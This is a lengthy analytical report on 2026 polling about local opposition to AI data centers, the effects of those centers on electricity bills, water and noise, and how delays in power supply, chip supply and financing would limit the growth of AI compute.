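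Individual cases suggest that an offer has to address the opponents' actual complaint. In San Marcos, Texas, opponents wanted to protect an aquifer, and a developer whose rezoning had failed came back with stricter limits on water use. The council still rejected the new proposal 5 to 2 in February 2026, after more than 130 public comments. By then the dispute had lasted almost a year, and residents had little reason to trust new promises from the same company.

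Secrecy makes local opposition worse. Gutierrez found that a lack of openness was the most consistent complaint across the seven cases studied in detail. In Indianapolis, Google hid behind a shell company for nearly six months before a local reporter identified it, and a larger offer to the township would not have made up for that secrecy. Naming the company and its power and water needs at the start would cost a developer almost nothing, except perhaps a higher price for the land.

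Binding obligations should also persuade people more than pledges do. Residents can't enforce a statement on a company's website, but a utility can collect the minimum payments required by a large-load tariff, and a county can enforce permit conditions.

Developers could afford to offer far more than they usually do. Paying $10,000 to each of 10,000 nearby households would cost $100 million, or at most 0.5% of the price of the imagined 500 MW site. Some residents would see the money as a bribe, and it wouldn't reduce the noise from gas turbines. But it would go directly to the people who live near the data center, unlike tax payments, which go to the county.

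## What surveys and price studies show about residents' reasons

American polls in 2026 found that most people oppose a data center near them, and that higher electricity bills are among their main worries. Price studies only partly support that worry, because the effect on household bills depends on whether the local grid has spare capacity and on who pays to expand it if it doesn't.

### How opposition grew

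In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans about "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. Fewer people (53%) opposed a local nuclear plant. Democrats were the most likely to strongly oppose a data center (56%), followed by independents (48%) and Republicans (39%).

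Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The later survey, of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed.

The change since early 2025 is even larger. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) compares three online surveys in which registered voters said whether they would support data centers across the country, in their local area and on property near their home.

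| Where | March 2025: support / oppose | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the country | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| Local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near their home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Heatmap has asked an identically worded question four times. In August 2025, 43% of voters supported a data center near them and 42% opposed it. A year later, about 75% opposed one, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the same year, and that even among Republicans, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points.

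People object more to a hypothetical data center the closer it would be to them, but living near a real one seems to make little difference. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center and that their views on its effects were similar to everyone else's. But five miles is too far to hear a cooling fan, and 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, where many look like ordinary warehouses, so the result is weak evidence about people who live next to a 500 MW site on former farmland.

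Many people also don't know that they live near a data center. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near one, based on a survey of 6,872 voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners. That figure includes only opponents who were sure they lived near one, so it partly measures awareness.

### How the question changes the answer

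Polls taken in the summer of 2026 put opposition between 41% and 75%. The lowest figure comes from a July poll for Politico, which asked about a site within three miles of home. BTW Media reports that 41% were opposed and 24% in favor, so about a third took neither side. Gallup's question offered no middle answer, and nearly everyone chose a side. Among people who took a side, 63% were opposed in the Politico poll, 72% in Gallup's and 81% in Annenberg's, so the treatment of undecided people explains only part of the spread.

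The upward trend in opposition is more reliable than the level in any single poll, because every pollster that repeated its own question found an increase. Opposition may still be rising. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found that 57% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community in November, up from 52% in June.

Mentioning AI in a survey question has a small effect on opposition to data centers. Change Research tested two versions of its April question, one of which said that data centers power technologies such as AI. National opposition was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the local answers hardly differed. By 2026, most people probably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

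Support for data centers changes more when the question names a different purpose. In an August poll of 2,007 adults, supporters led opponents by 18 points when the data centers were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by 2 points when they were for training AI models. These figures come from *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy institute that favors building more data centers.

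### What people object to

Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 15% named higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

People agree with many more complaints when a pollster reads them out. In a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for ARI, a group that campaigns for rules on AI, at least 73% said they were concerned about each problem listed (*Data Center National Polling*, 2026). *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey with a more neutral format, which asked 10,548 adults in July and August whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things.

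| Objection | In opponents' own words (Gallup) | Concerned when asked (ARI) | "Mostly bad" (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 15% | 77% | 50% |
| Water | 18% | 74% | Not asked |
| Noise | Part of 16% for all pollution | 73% | Not asked |
| Land, traffic and quality of life | About 20% | Not asked | 49% |
| Air pollution and the environment | Part of 16% for all pollution | Not asked | 54% |
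| Local jobs | Not reported | Not asked | 24% |
| AI itself | Most of the remaining answers | Not asked | Not asked |

People rank bills at or near the top when pollsters supply a list of concerns, but they mention water and energy use slightly more often than bills when they give their own reasons. In ARI's survey, 77% were concerned about deals negotiated without public input, the same share as were concerned about bills. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) describes a February survey in which rural residents worried most about electricity costs, then the loss of farmland, then water.

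The reasons people give may not be the ones that decide their view. In November 2025 the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans what a large data center would do to their area, then tested which beliefs best predicted support. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other belief. The apparent effect of electricity prices fell by about half once the analysis included the other beliefs, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). But quality of life is a broad term, and someone who already dislikes the project will probably say it would make the area worse, so the answer may partly restate their view of the project.

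Researchers disagree about the role of AI itself. The pollster behind the ITIF survey thinks opposition is rising because people are growing more concerned about AI in general. An experiment at the University of Virginia also suggests this. It compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three on their own merits but use data centers to judge the whole AI industry.

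Distrust of AI does not explain Annenberg's figures well. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer). Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about the technology, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. Distrust of AI may explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, but news about bills, water and local disputes seems to better explain the rapid rise in opposition in 2026.

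### How one data center can raise or lower a bill

Much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and wires that cost the same however much power people use. Spencer and Singh put these capital costs at around 40% to 60% of the total cost of a power system. A new customer who uses spare capacity helps pay these costs, so everyone else can pay less. Data centers are well suited to this because their average use is 75% to 90% of their own peak.

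If there is no spare capacity, the utility has to build plants and lines, which usually cost more than the old ones that customers have partly paid off. Data centers also tend to reserve more capacity than they use at first, so the utility may, for example, build for 500 MW and collect revenue on 200 MW.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 40 TWh, which works out to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $500 toward those costs. The imagined 500 MW site would add 3.5 TWh of sales. Suppose it also needs $2.5 billion of new plants and lines, which cost $250 million a year to pay off. If the data center pays that itself, plus its share of the existing costs, the household's part becomes:

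$2,000 million ÷ 43.5 TWh × 10,000 kilowatt-hours = $460.

If all customers share the new cost, it becomes:

$2,250 million ÷ 43.5 TWh × 10,000 kilowatt-hours = $517.

| Case | Household pays per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 | None |
| Data center pays for the upgrades | $460 | $40 less |
| All customers share the upgrades | $517 | $17 more |
| Shared, and the site uses half the expected energy | $539 | $39 more |
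| Shared, and the site never opens | $563 | $63 more |

Households fare worst if residents defeat the data center after the utility has built the line to serve it. Minimum payments and exit fees in large-load tariffs are meant to keep households from paying for that unused line.

Paying for upgrades doesn't prevent every increase in household bills. In a region short of power plants, the data center's demand brings more expensive plants into use and raises the market price for all buyers. If that adds half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the household pays another $50, which more than cancels its $40 saving. Prices can also rise when a data center contracts for an existing plant's output, because the plant's former customers then have to buy elsewhere.

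### What the price studies found

Spencer and Singh compared changes in electricity demand with changes in inflation-adjusted retail prices across American states, European Union countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore from 2019 to 2024. They found only a weak relationship between the two. American states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price increases, and in Europe prices often rose while demand was flat or falling.

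This comparison doesn't control for fuel prices, taxes or network charges. In 2025, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory separated the causes better by using statistical models of state prices that also included influences such as wildfires and the cost of gas. They too found that growth in demand had tended to keep average prices down. This is plausibly because fixed costs were spread over more sales, but low prices could also have attracted the demand, since data center developers look for states where power is cheap and plentiful. State averages can also hide price increases around a single crowded cluster of data centers.

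The estimates from PJM's market monitor seem to contradict these studies. The monitor compares the cost of each capacity auction with what it would have been without data centers' demand, and it attributed $6.3 billion to data centers in the July 2026 auction. Spread over the roughly 800 TWh that PJM's customers use each year, that is about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $80 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. This figure is rough because utilities allocate capacity costs according to customers' use at peak hours, and data centers pay part of the bill themselves.

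Both findings can be right, because the state studies end before PJM's capacity price rose about ninefold for the year starting in June 2025. They mostly describe years when many American grids still had spare capacity. The monitor's figures are the better guide to what PJM households will pay in the next few years, because the PJM market no longer has spare capacity.

Data centers' share of the blame for the increase is still debatable. Spencer and Singh point out that PJM's prices also rose because new power plants waited years for connections and because PJM lowered the capacity credit of some gas plants. If PJM had had more plants, the same data centers would have raised prices less. The monitor has criticized the auction design as too sensitive to modeling assumptions, which is a reason to treat its own estimate with caution.

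In Texas, fast growth has not led traders to expect higher prices. In March 2026, contracts for power delivered in northern Texas were priced at similar levels through 2030, apart from large seasonal swings. Traders apparently expected new solar farms, wind farms and batteries to keep up with demand, or doubted that most of the data centers in the queue would open. Few people trade contracts for dates that far ahead, so the prices are an imperfect forecast.

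Some reports make data centers' effect on household bills look larger than it is. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs more than doubled in neighborhoods with data centers. Wholesale power is only part of a household bill, and its price also depends on fuel costs and congested power lines. Bove adds that in most of the country, storm damage and utilities' other spending have probably raised bills more than data centers have.

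### Water, noise and jobs

Water use is small nationally but can be large for one town. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023, or roughly 0.1% of what public water systems supply. A single site that cools itself entirely by evaporation is another matter. The imagined 500 MW site gives off about 400 MW of heat on average, and evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules:

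400 megajoules a second ÷ 2.4 = 167 liters a second, or 14.4 million liters a day.

That is about as much water as 45,000 Americans use at home. A small town with a limited aquifer has good reason to object. The developer could avoid most of that water use with dry cooling.

A national average for noise would be of little use because noise depends so much on a site's layout. Sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the cooling equipment produces 65 decibels at 100 meters, the level is 59 at 200 meters and 47 at 800 meters. The World Health Organization recommends keeping road noise at night below 45 decibels. Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly than noise from one machine, and the usual decibel scale gives little weight to the low hum that neighbors complain about most. Residents close to a site can therefore have valid complaints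 about noise even when the site meets the local limit.

Strong evidence supports the complaint about jobs, although few people raise it. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, many of them contractors, after a construction peak of about 1,500 workers. The imagined site would be larger, but even with 500 permanent workers it would cost at least $40 million per job. Yet 55% of the people who told Gallup they wanted a local data center gave jobs as a reason. If more of them learned how few jobs are permanent, support might fall further. Tax revenue is usually a better argument for a data center, unless the county has waived most of it.

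### Which objections better terms could remove

Binding terms could resolve much of the complaint about bills. A contract can require the data center to pay for its own substation, line and power plants, even if it opens late or half empty. The terms can't fully protect households from higher market prices until enough new plants open, and no county can get those plants built alone. Water and noise are easier to address, because a permit can require dry cooling, a minimum distance from homes and a noise limit that covers low frequencies. Publishing the agreement before the vote would address the complaint about secret deals.

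ARI's poll suggests that such terms matter. In it, 58% of voters would allow a data center that disclosed its electricity use, paid the full cost of the grid equipment it needed and went through public review, while 24% would stop it. The 58% is probably too high, because respondents had already answered a series of questions about rules for data centers and were told to assume that the company would keep its promises. In the same survey, 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities.

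Money might persuade some residents who don't already support a local data center. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how large a one-time tax rebate would make them say they supported one. Among the roughly five in six who didn't already support it, the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, about 1% of the price of the hypothetical data center. But $10,000 would be enough for only about half of this group, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

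No permit condition can satisfy someone who wants farmland to stay farmland or who opposes AI. In the ITIF poll, 49% of respondents would rather leave nearby land unused than have a data center on it, even if it had no other viable use. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that some opponents see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI. Lower bills would give these people little reason to change their minds, and they may be the most willing to attend a hearing or pay for a lawsuit.

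## How delays in power would change the growth of AI compute

Opening a data center late delays the use of the chips meant for it. But AI compute, the total calculating capacity available for training and running AI models, depends on the efficiency of chips as well as the supply of power. New chips perform more calculations per unit of energy, so compute can grow quickly even when the electricity supply grows slowly.

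### From gigawatts to calculations

Four factors multiply together:

AI compute = power available to AI sites × share that reaches the chips × utilization × calculations per unit of energy

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. This method counts chips in warehouses as if they were running, so a shortage of powered sites would not lower the estimate. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centers drew about 18 GW on average in 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from chips that arrived during the year or ran below their rated power, but some chips may have been waiting for electricity.

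The multiplier of 2.5 means that 40% of a site's power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI also calculates that a site at its peak draws 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. So of every 100 MW, about 40 MW goes to the AI chips, 31 MW to other computing equipment such as ordinary processors and network switches, and 29 MW to cooling, lighting and conversion losses.

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated it from 111 test runs of a large language model on Nvidia chips. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, as it usually is while a model processes a prompt. They reached 30% of their rated memory speed when fetching data from memory was the limit, as it usually is while a model generates its reply.

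The last factor is the chips' energy efficiency. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts use as a standard unit of compute, can do up to 1.4 trillion calculations a second for each watt it draws, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Suppose the imagined 500 MW site used H100s at 40% utilization, which is a guess:

500 million watts × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1.4 trillion = 112 billion billion calculations a second.

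*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that training a recent leading model takes around 100 trillion trillion calculations. The site could do that many in about ten days, or sooner with newer chips.

### Why compute grows faster than power

| Factor | Recent value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for AI chips and their sites | About 30 GW, end of 2025 | Roughly doubles each year |
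| Share that reaches the chips | About 40% | Assumed constant |
| Utilization | 65% of calculating speed or 30% of memory speed | Assumed constant |
| Calculations per unit of energy | 1.4 trillion per joule for an H100 | About 40% a year |

On these figures, compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year. Power accounts for about two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale and efficiency for the other third.

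Estimates based on chip sales are similar. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but growth is slowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year.

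At the largest sites, computing capacity has also grown faster than power. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so compute per watt rose by about 43% a year. All these estimates come from Epoch AI, so they are less independent than they look.

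The formula also gives a rough idea of how slower growth in power would affect compute. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused sites to triple from 2025 to 2030. If chips also improved by 40% a year, compute would grow 16-fold over those five years, or about 1.74-fold a year. If power doubled every year instead, compute would grow about 170-fold.

The 16-fold figure is probably a little high because the 40% improvement applies only to the best new chips. When power grows slowly, new chips make up a smaller share of the chips in use unless owners also replace old ones, so average efficiency improves more slowly.

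### What a delay removes

The IEA reportedly expects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, about three quarters of it for AI. Suppose a fifth of the total is late:

120 GW × 1/5 × 3/4 = 18 GW.

The 18 GW equals the capacity of 36 sites like the imagined one. The calculation assumes that AI sites are as likely to be late as other data centers and that none of the late sites has opened by the target date. It also treats the 120 GW as a plan with no allowance for delays. The IEA's own projection already allows for them, so subtracting the 18 GW from it would count delays twice.

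The shortfall depends heavily on how late the sites open. Suppose developers plan to add the 90 GW of AI capacity evenly over five years, or 18 GW a year, and every late site opens one year late. By the target date, all the late sites from the first four years are running, and only a fifth of the last year's 18 GW, or 3.6 GW, is missing. With a two-year delay, 7.2 GW is missing. Both figures would be somewhat higher if developers planned to add more of the capacity in the later years.

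A second calculation measures the loss in compute. Suppose planned compute doubles every year and every site opens six months late. On any given date, companies have the compute they had planned to have six months earlier:

1 ÷ 2^0.5 = 71% of the planned level.

If only a fifth of the sites are late, companies have:

0.8 + (0.2 × 0.71) = 94% of the planned level.

This assumes smooth growth, late sites with the same mix of chips as the others, and chips that wait for their building instead of going somewhere else. The planned growth rate also matters:

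| Planned growth in compute | All sites six months late | A fifth of sites six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74-fold a year | 76% | 95% |
| 2-fold a year | 71% | 94% |
| 2.8-fold a year | 60% | 92% |

Companies that hadn't already bought their chips could avoid part of the loss in the last row by filling each late site with the best chips available when it opened. Power would still be six months behind schedule, but chip efficiency would not, so a delay to every site would leave 71% of planned compute instead of 60%.

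A constant delay doesn't lower the growth rate. If compute is planned to double every year and every site opens six months late, compute still doubles every year, half a year behind the plan. Growth slows while delays are getting longer. If the delay grew by two months every year, compute would double every 14.4 months instead of every 12. A lengthening wait, like the quoted wait for gas turbines in 2026, can therefore slow growth more than a long wait that developers have already included in their schedules.

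### Whether money can buy power in time

Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for AI than people think (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

The costs of the imagined 500 MW site support this. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, which is a guess, the owner would spend about $280 million a year on the 3.5 TWh the site uses, a small sum for a site that costs at least $20 billion. Opening six months earlier is worth about $2 billion, so the owner could pay twice the normal price for electricity for seven years and still break even.

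Ostrovsky also points out that American power generation has barely grown for decades because demand hasn't grown either. On this view, past slow growth is weak evidence of how fast companies can build once someone is willing to pay. The best example of fast construction is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center in Memphis online in 122 days.

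Other developers may find that example hard to repeat. Ostrovsky notes that the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and that University of Tennessee researchers found spikes in nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. If the report is right, some of the speed came from leaving out equipment that a stricter regulator would have required. A developer that wants 500 MW would also need more than three times as much power and have to find turbines in a much tighter market.

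Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them. The median wait for new power plants has risen to 55 months. Offering a high price may persuade another customer to give up its place, but it doesn't eliminate the wait.

New gas plants will also be scarce through 2027. SemiAnalysis examined records of 40,000 generators and forecast that the United States would add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with more from 2028. Even if all of that capacity served AI, it would supply less than 20 GW over the two years, while memory factories can support up to 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide.

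The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about timing. SemiAnalysis expects companies to bypass the grid by generating their own power, which requires them to pay more to get it sooner. Ostrovsky says only that the United States will "probably" keep up with demand.

Buyers' willingness to pay high prices is a good reason to expect enough power in the early 2030s, because manufacturers will have had the time and money to expand by then. It is a weaker reason to expect enough in 2027 and 2028, when most available turbines and large transformers will come from existing factories. If a county refuses to rezone the land, being willing to pay more doesn't help much, except to get a site somewhere else.

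### Why shortages don't add up

Suppose companies plan to add 30 GW of AI capacity in a year. Chip factories can supply enough chips for 25 GW, developers can power 22 GW, and lenders and shareholders will pay for 28 GW. The companies will add 22 GW, the smallest of the three. Subtracting all three shortfalls (5, 8 and 2 GW) from the planned 30 GW would wrongly give 15 GW.

In this example, power is the binding limit, so more chips or money would not increase the total. Removing the power shortage completely would add only 3 GW, because chips would then become the limit.

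Counts of late sites overlap too. Suppose grid delays affect 20% of sites, equipment shortages 15% and local opposition 10%. If they all affect different sites, 45% of sites are late. If they affect the same ones, only 20% are late. If each problem strikes independently of the others, the share is:

1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 39%.

A Stanford course website uses the same weakest-link rule and names energy capacity, which it says is growing by only 15% a year, as the current limit on AI compute. But the power available to AI must have grown much faster, because compute grew by about 160% in the past year while chips became only about 40% more efficient. AI companies have been taking a larger share of a slowly growing supply. The rule is sound, but it should be applied to the growth of power for AI sites, not of energy capacity in general.

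### Which limit binds first

In late 2026, the supply of chips probably still limits the world's total AI compute more than power does. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, demand for chips continues to exceed supply. The chipmaker TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Companies would have less reason to compete for chips if they had nowhere to run them. However, strong demand isn't conclusive evidence, because buyers order chips before they know which of their sites will be late.

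Chip supply can also grow much faster than the power supply of a whole region. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 between the second and third quarters of 2026. The total computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

China is the clearest case of chips limiting compute, because American export controls restrict its access to the best ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. More electricity would do little to close that gap.

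The Information identifies capital as the main bottleneck and puts the total investment required by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

So far, lenders have covered the gap between AI companies' revenue and the cost of expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, paid for an expansion it announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic to lease. Five other projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic.

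Guarantees from suppliers made much of this possible. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Investors were therefore willing to lend only a small part of the money on Anthropic's promise alone, and at a higher interest rate. This is good evidence that finance was not the binding limit in early 2026. It's weaker evidence about companies with slow revenue growth, because Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May.

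Late power can also strain a project's finances. Lake Mariner, one of the five projects, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, or about $248 million in interest a year. Its tenant starts paying rent on each building only when that building is delivered, so a six-month delay to the whole project would mean roughly $124 million of interest with no rent to cover it. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labor, as well as late permits, among the causes of delay. If enough projects miss their dates, lenders will charge more for the next ones.

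Chips will probably limit the world's total AI compute through 2027. Power could become the main limit in 2028 and 2029, because memory production can expand sooner than turbine deliveries can. At some sites, power is already the main limit. A sharp fall in AI companies' revenue growth would make finance the main limit instead.

### Why AI companies ran short in 2026

Anthropic had the most visible compute shortage. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the company's server capacity was not keeping up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Some business customers switched to competitors because of the outages, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

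Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could grow 80-fold in 2026 and that this had greatly increased its need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, according to Axios. If they buy too much, they lose money on idle chips. A company that planned for tenfold growth and got 80-fold growth would run short even if every data center opened on time.

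The newsletter FutureParty lists OpenAI's video generator, Sora, among the projects that companies dropped to free up compute. It attributes the shortage of compute to the growing use of AI agents.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that demand is growing faster than supply. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process them with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. Demand therefore nearly triples each year relative to supply. The estimates are very uncertain, because no one outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and many tokens come from small models that need little compute.

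Better hardware design may close some of the gap. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Agents work with long texts, so they benefit especially from faster memory and faster connections between chips.

These shortages are poor evidence that power was the binding limit in 2026. However, Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such fast growth.

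### How companies adapt

Anthropic's quickest way to get more compute was to use a data center that already had power. It now runs its models at Colossus 1, the Memphis site that its competitor SpaceXAI built. Such a deal gives one company more compute without adding any to the world's total.

The leading AI companies could take much more compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers had the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100s, and that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. By the formula above, 30 GW would run about 17 million H100s, so OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the total. Even if the total stopped growing, OpenAI could double its compute by outbidding other buyers for another tenth. A power shortage might therefore slow the leading companies much less than it slowed everyone else.

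Companies can also build in countries where power is available sooner. This suits training better than services that need instant replies, because training doesn't need to happen near users. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, so companies have room to build more elsewhere. But many other countries have their own problems. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the expansion of AI compute, but could disrupt investment from the Gulf.

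Splitting a training run between several sites would reduce the power a company needs at each one. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange and combine their updates over fiber-optic cables. Ostrovsky reports that training a leading model could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI described how a developer could spread a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

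Each of those sites would still need more than 800 MW on average, more than the imagined site. Splitting the run avoids one enormous grid connection, but it takes at least as much power in total, and the developer has to win approval in a dozen places. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they try splitting a run this way.

Data center owners can add compute without a new grid connection by replacing old chips. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, a chip four years newer does about 3.8 times as many calculations with the same energy. The imagined 500 MW site could then do the same work as 1.9 GW of the old chips. But the owner would have to buy the new chips, and an older building may lack the strong floors and liquid cooling that dense racks require. Replacement makes sense mainly when power is scarcer than chips, because otherwise owners would rather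 keep the old chips running alongside the new ones.

Finally, companies can prioritize their most important work. Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert, told Scientific American that companies could respond to a shortage by limiting how much each customer can use or by making smaller models the default. Epoch AI expects customers who want the best models to pay more for them, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users may not lose much, because small models have been catching up quickly with the previous year's best models.

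Companies face the same choice internally. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use for research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to models they never release. A company short of power could protect its largest training run by doing fewer experiments, but it would learn more slowly how to improve its next model.
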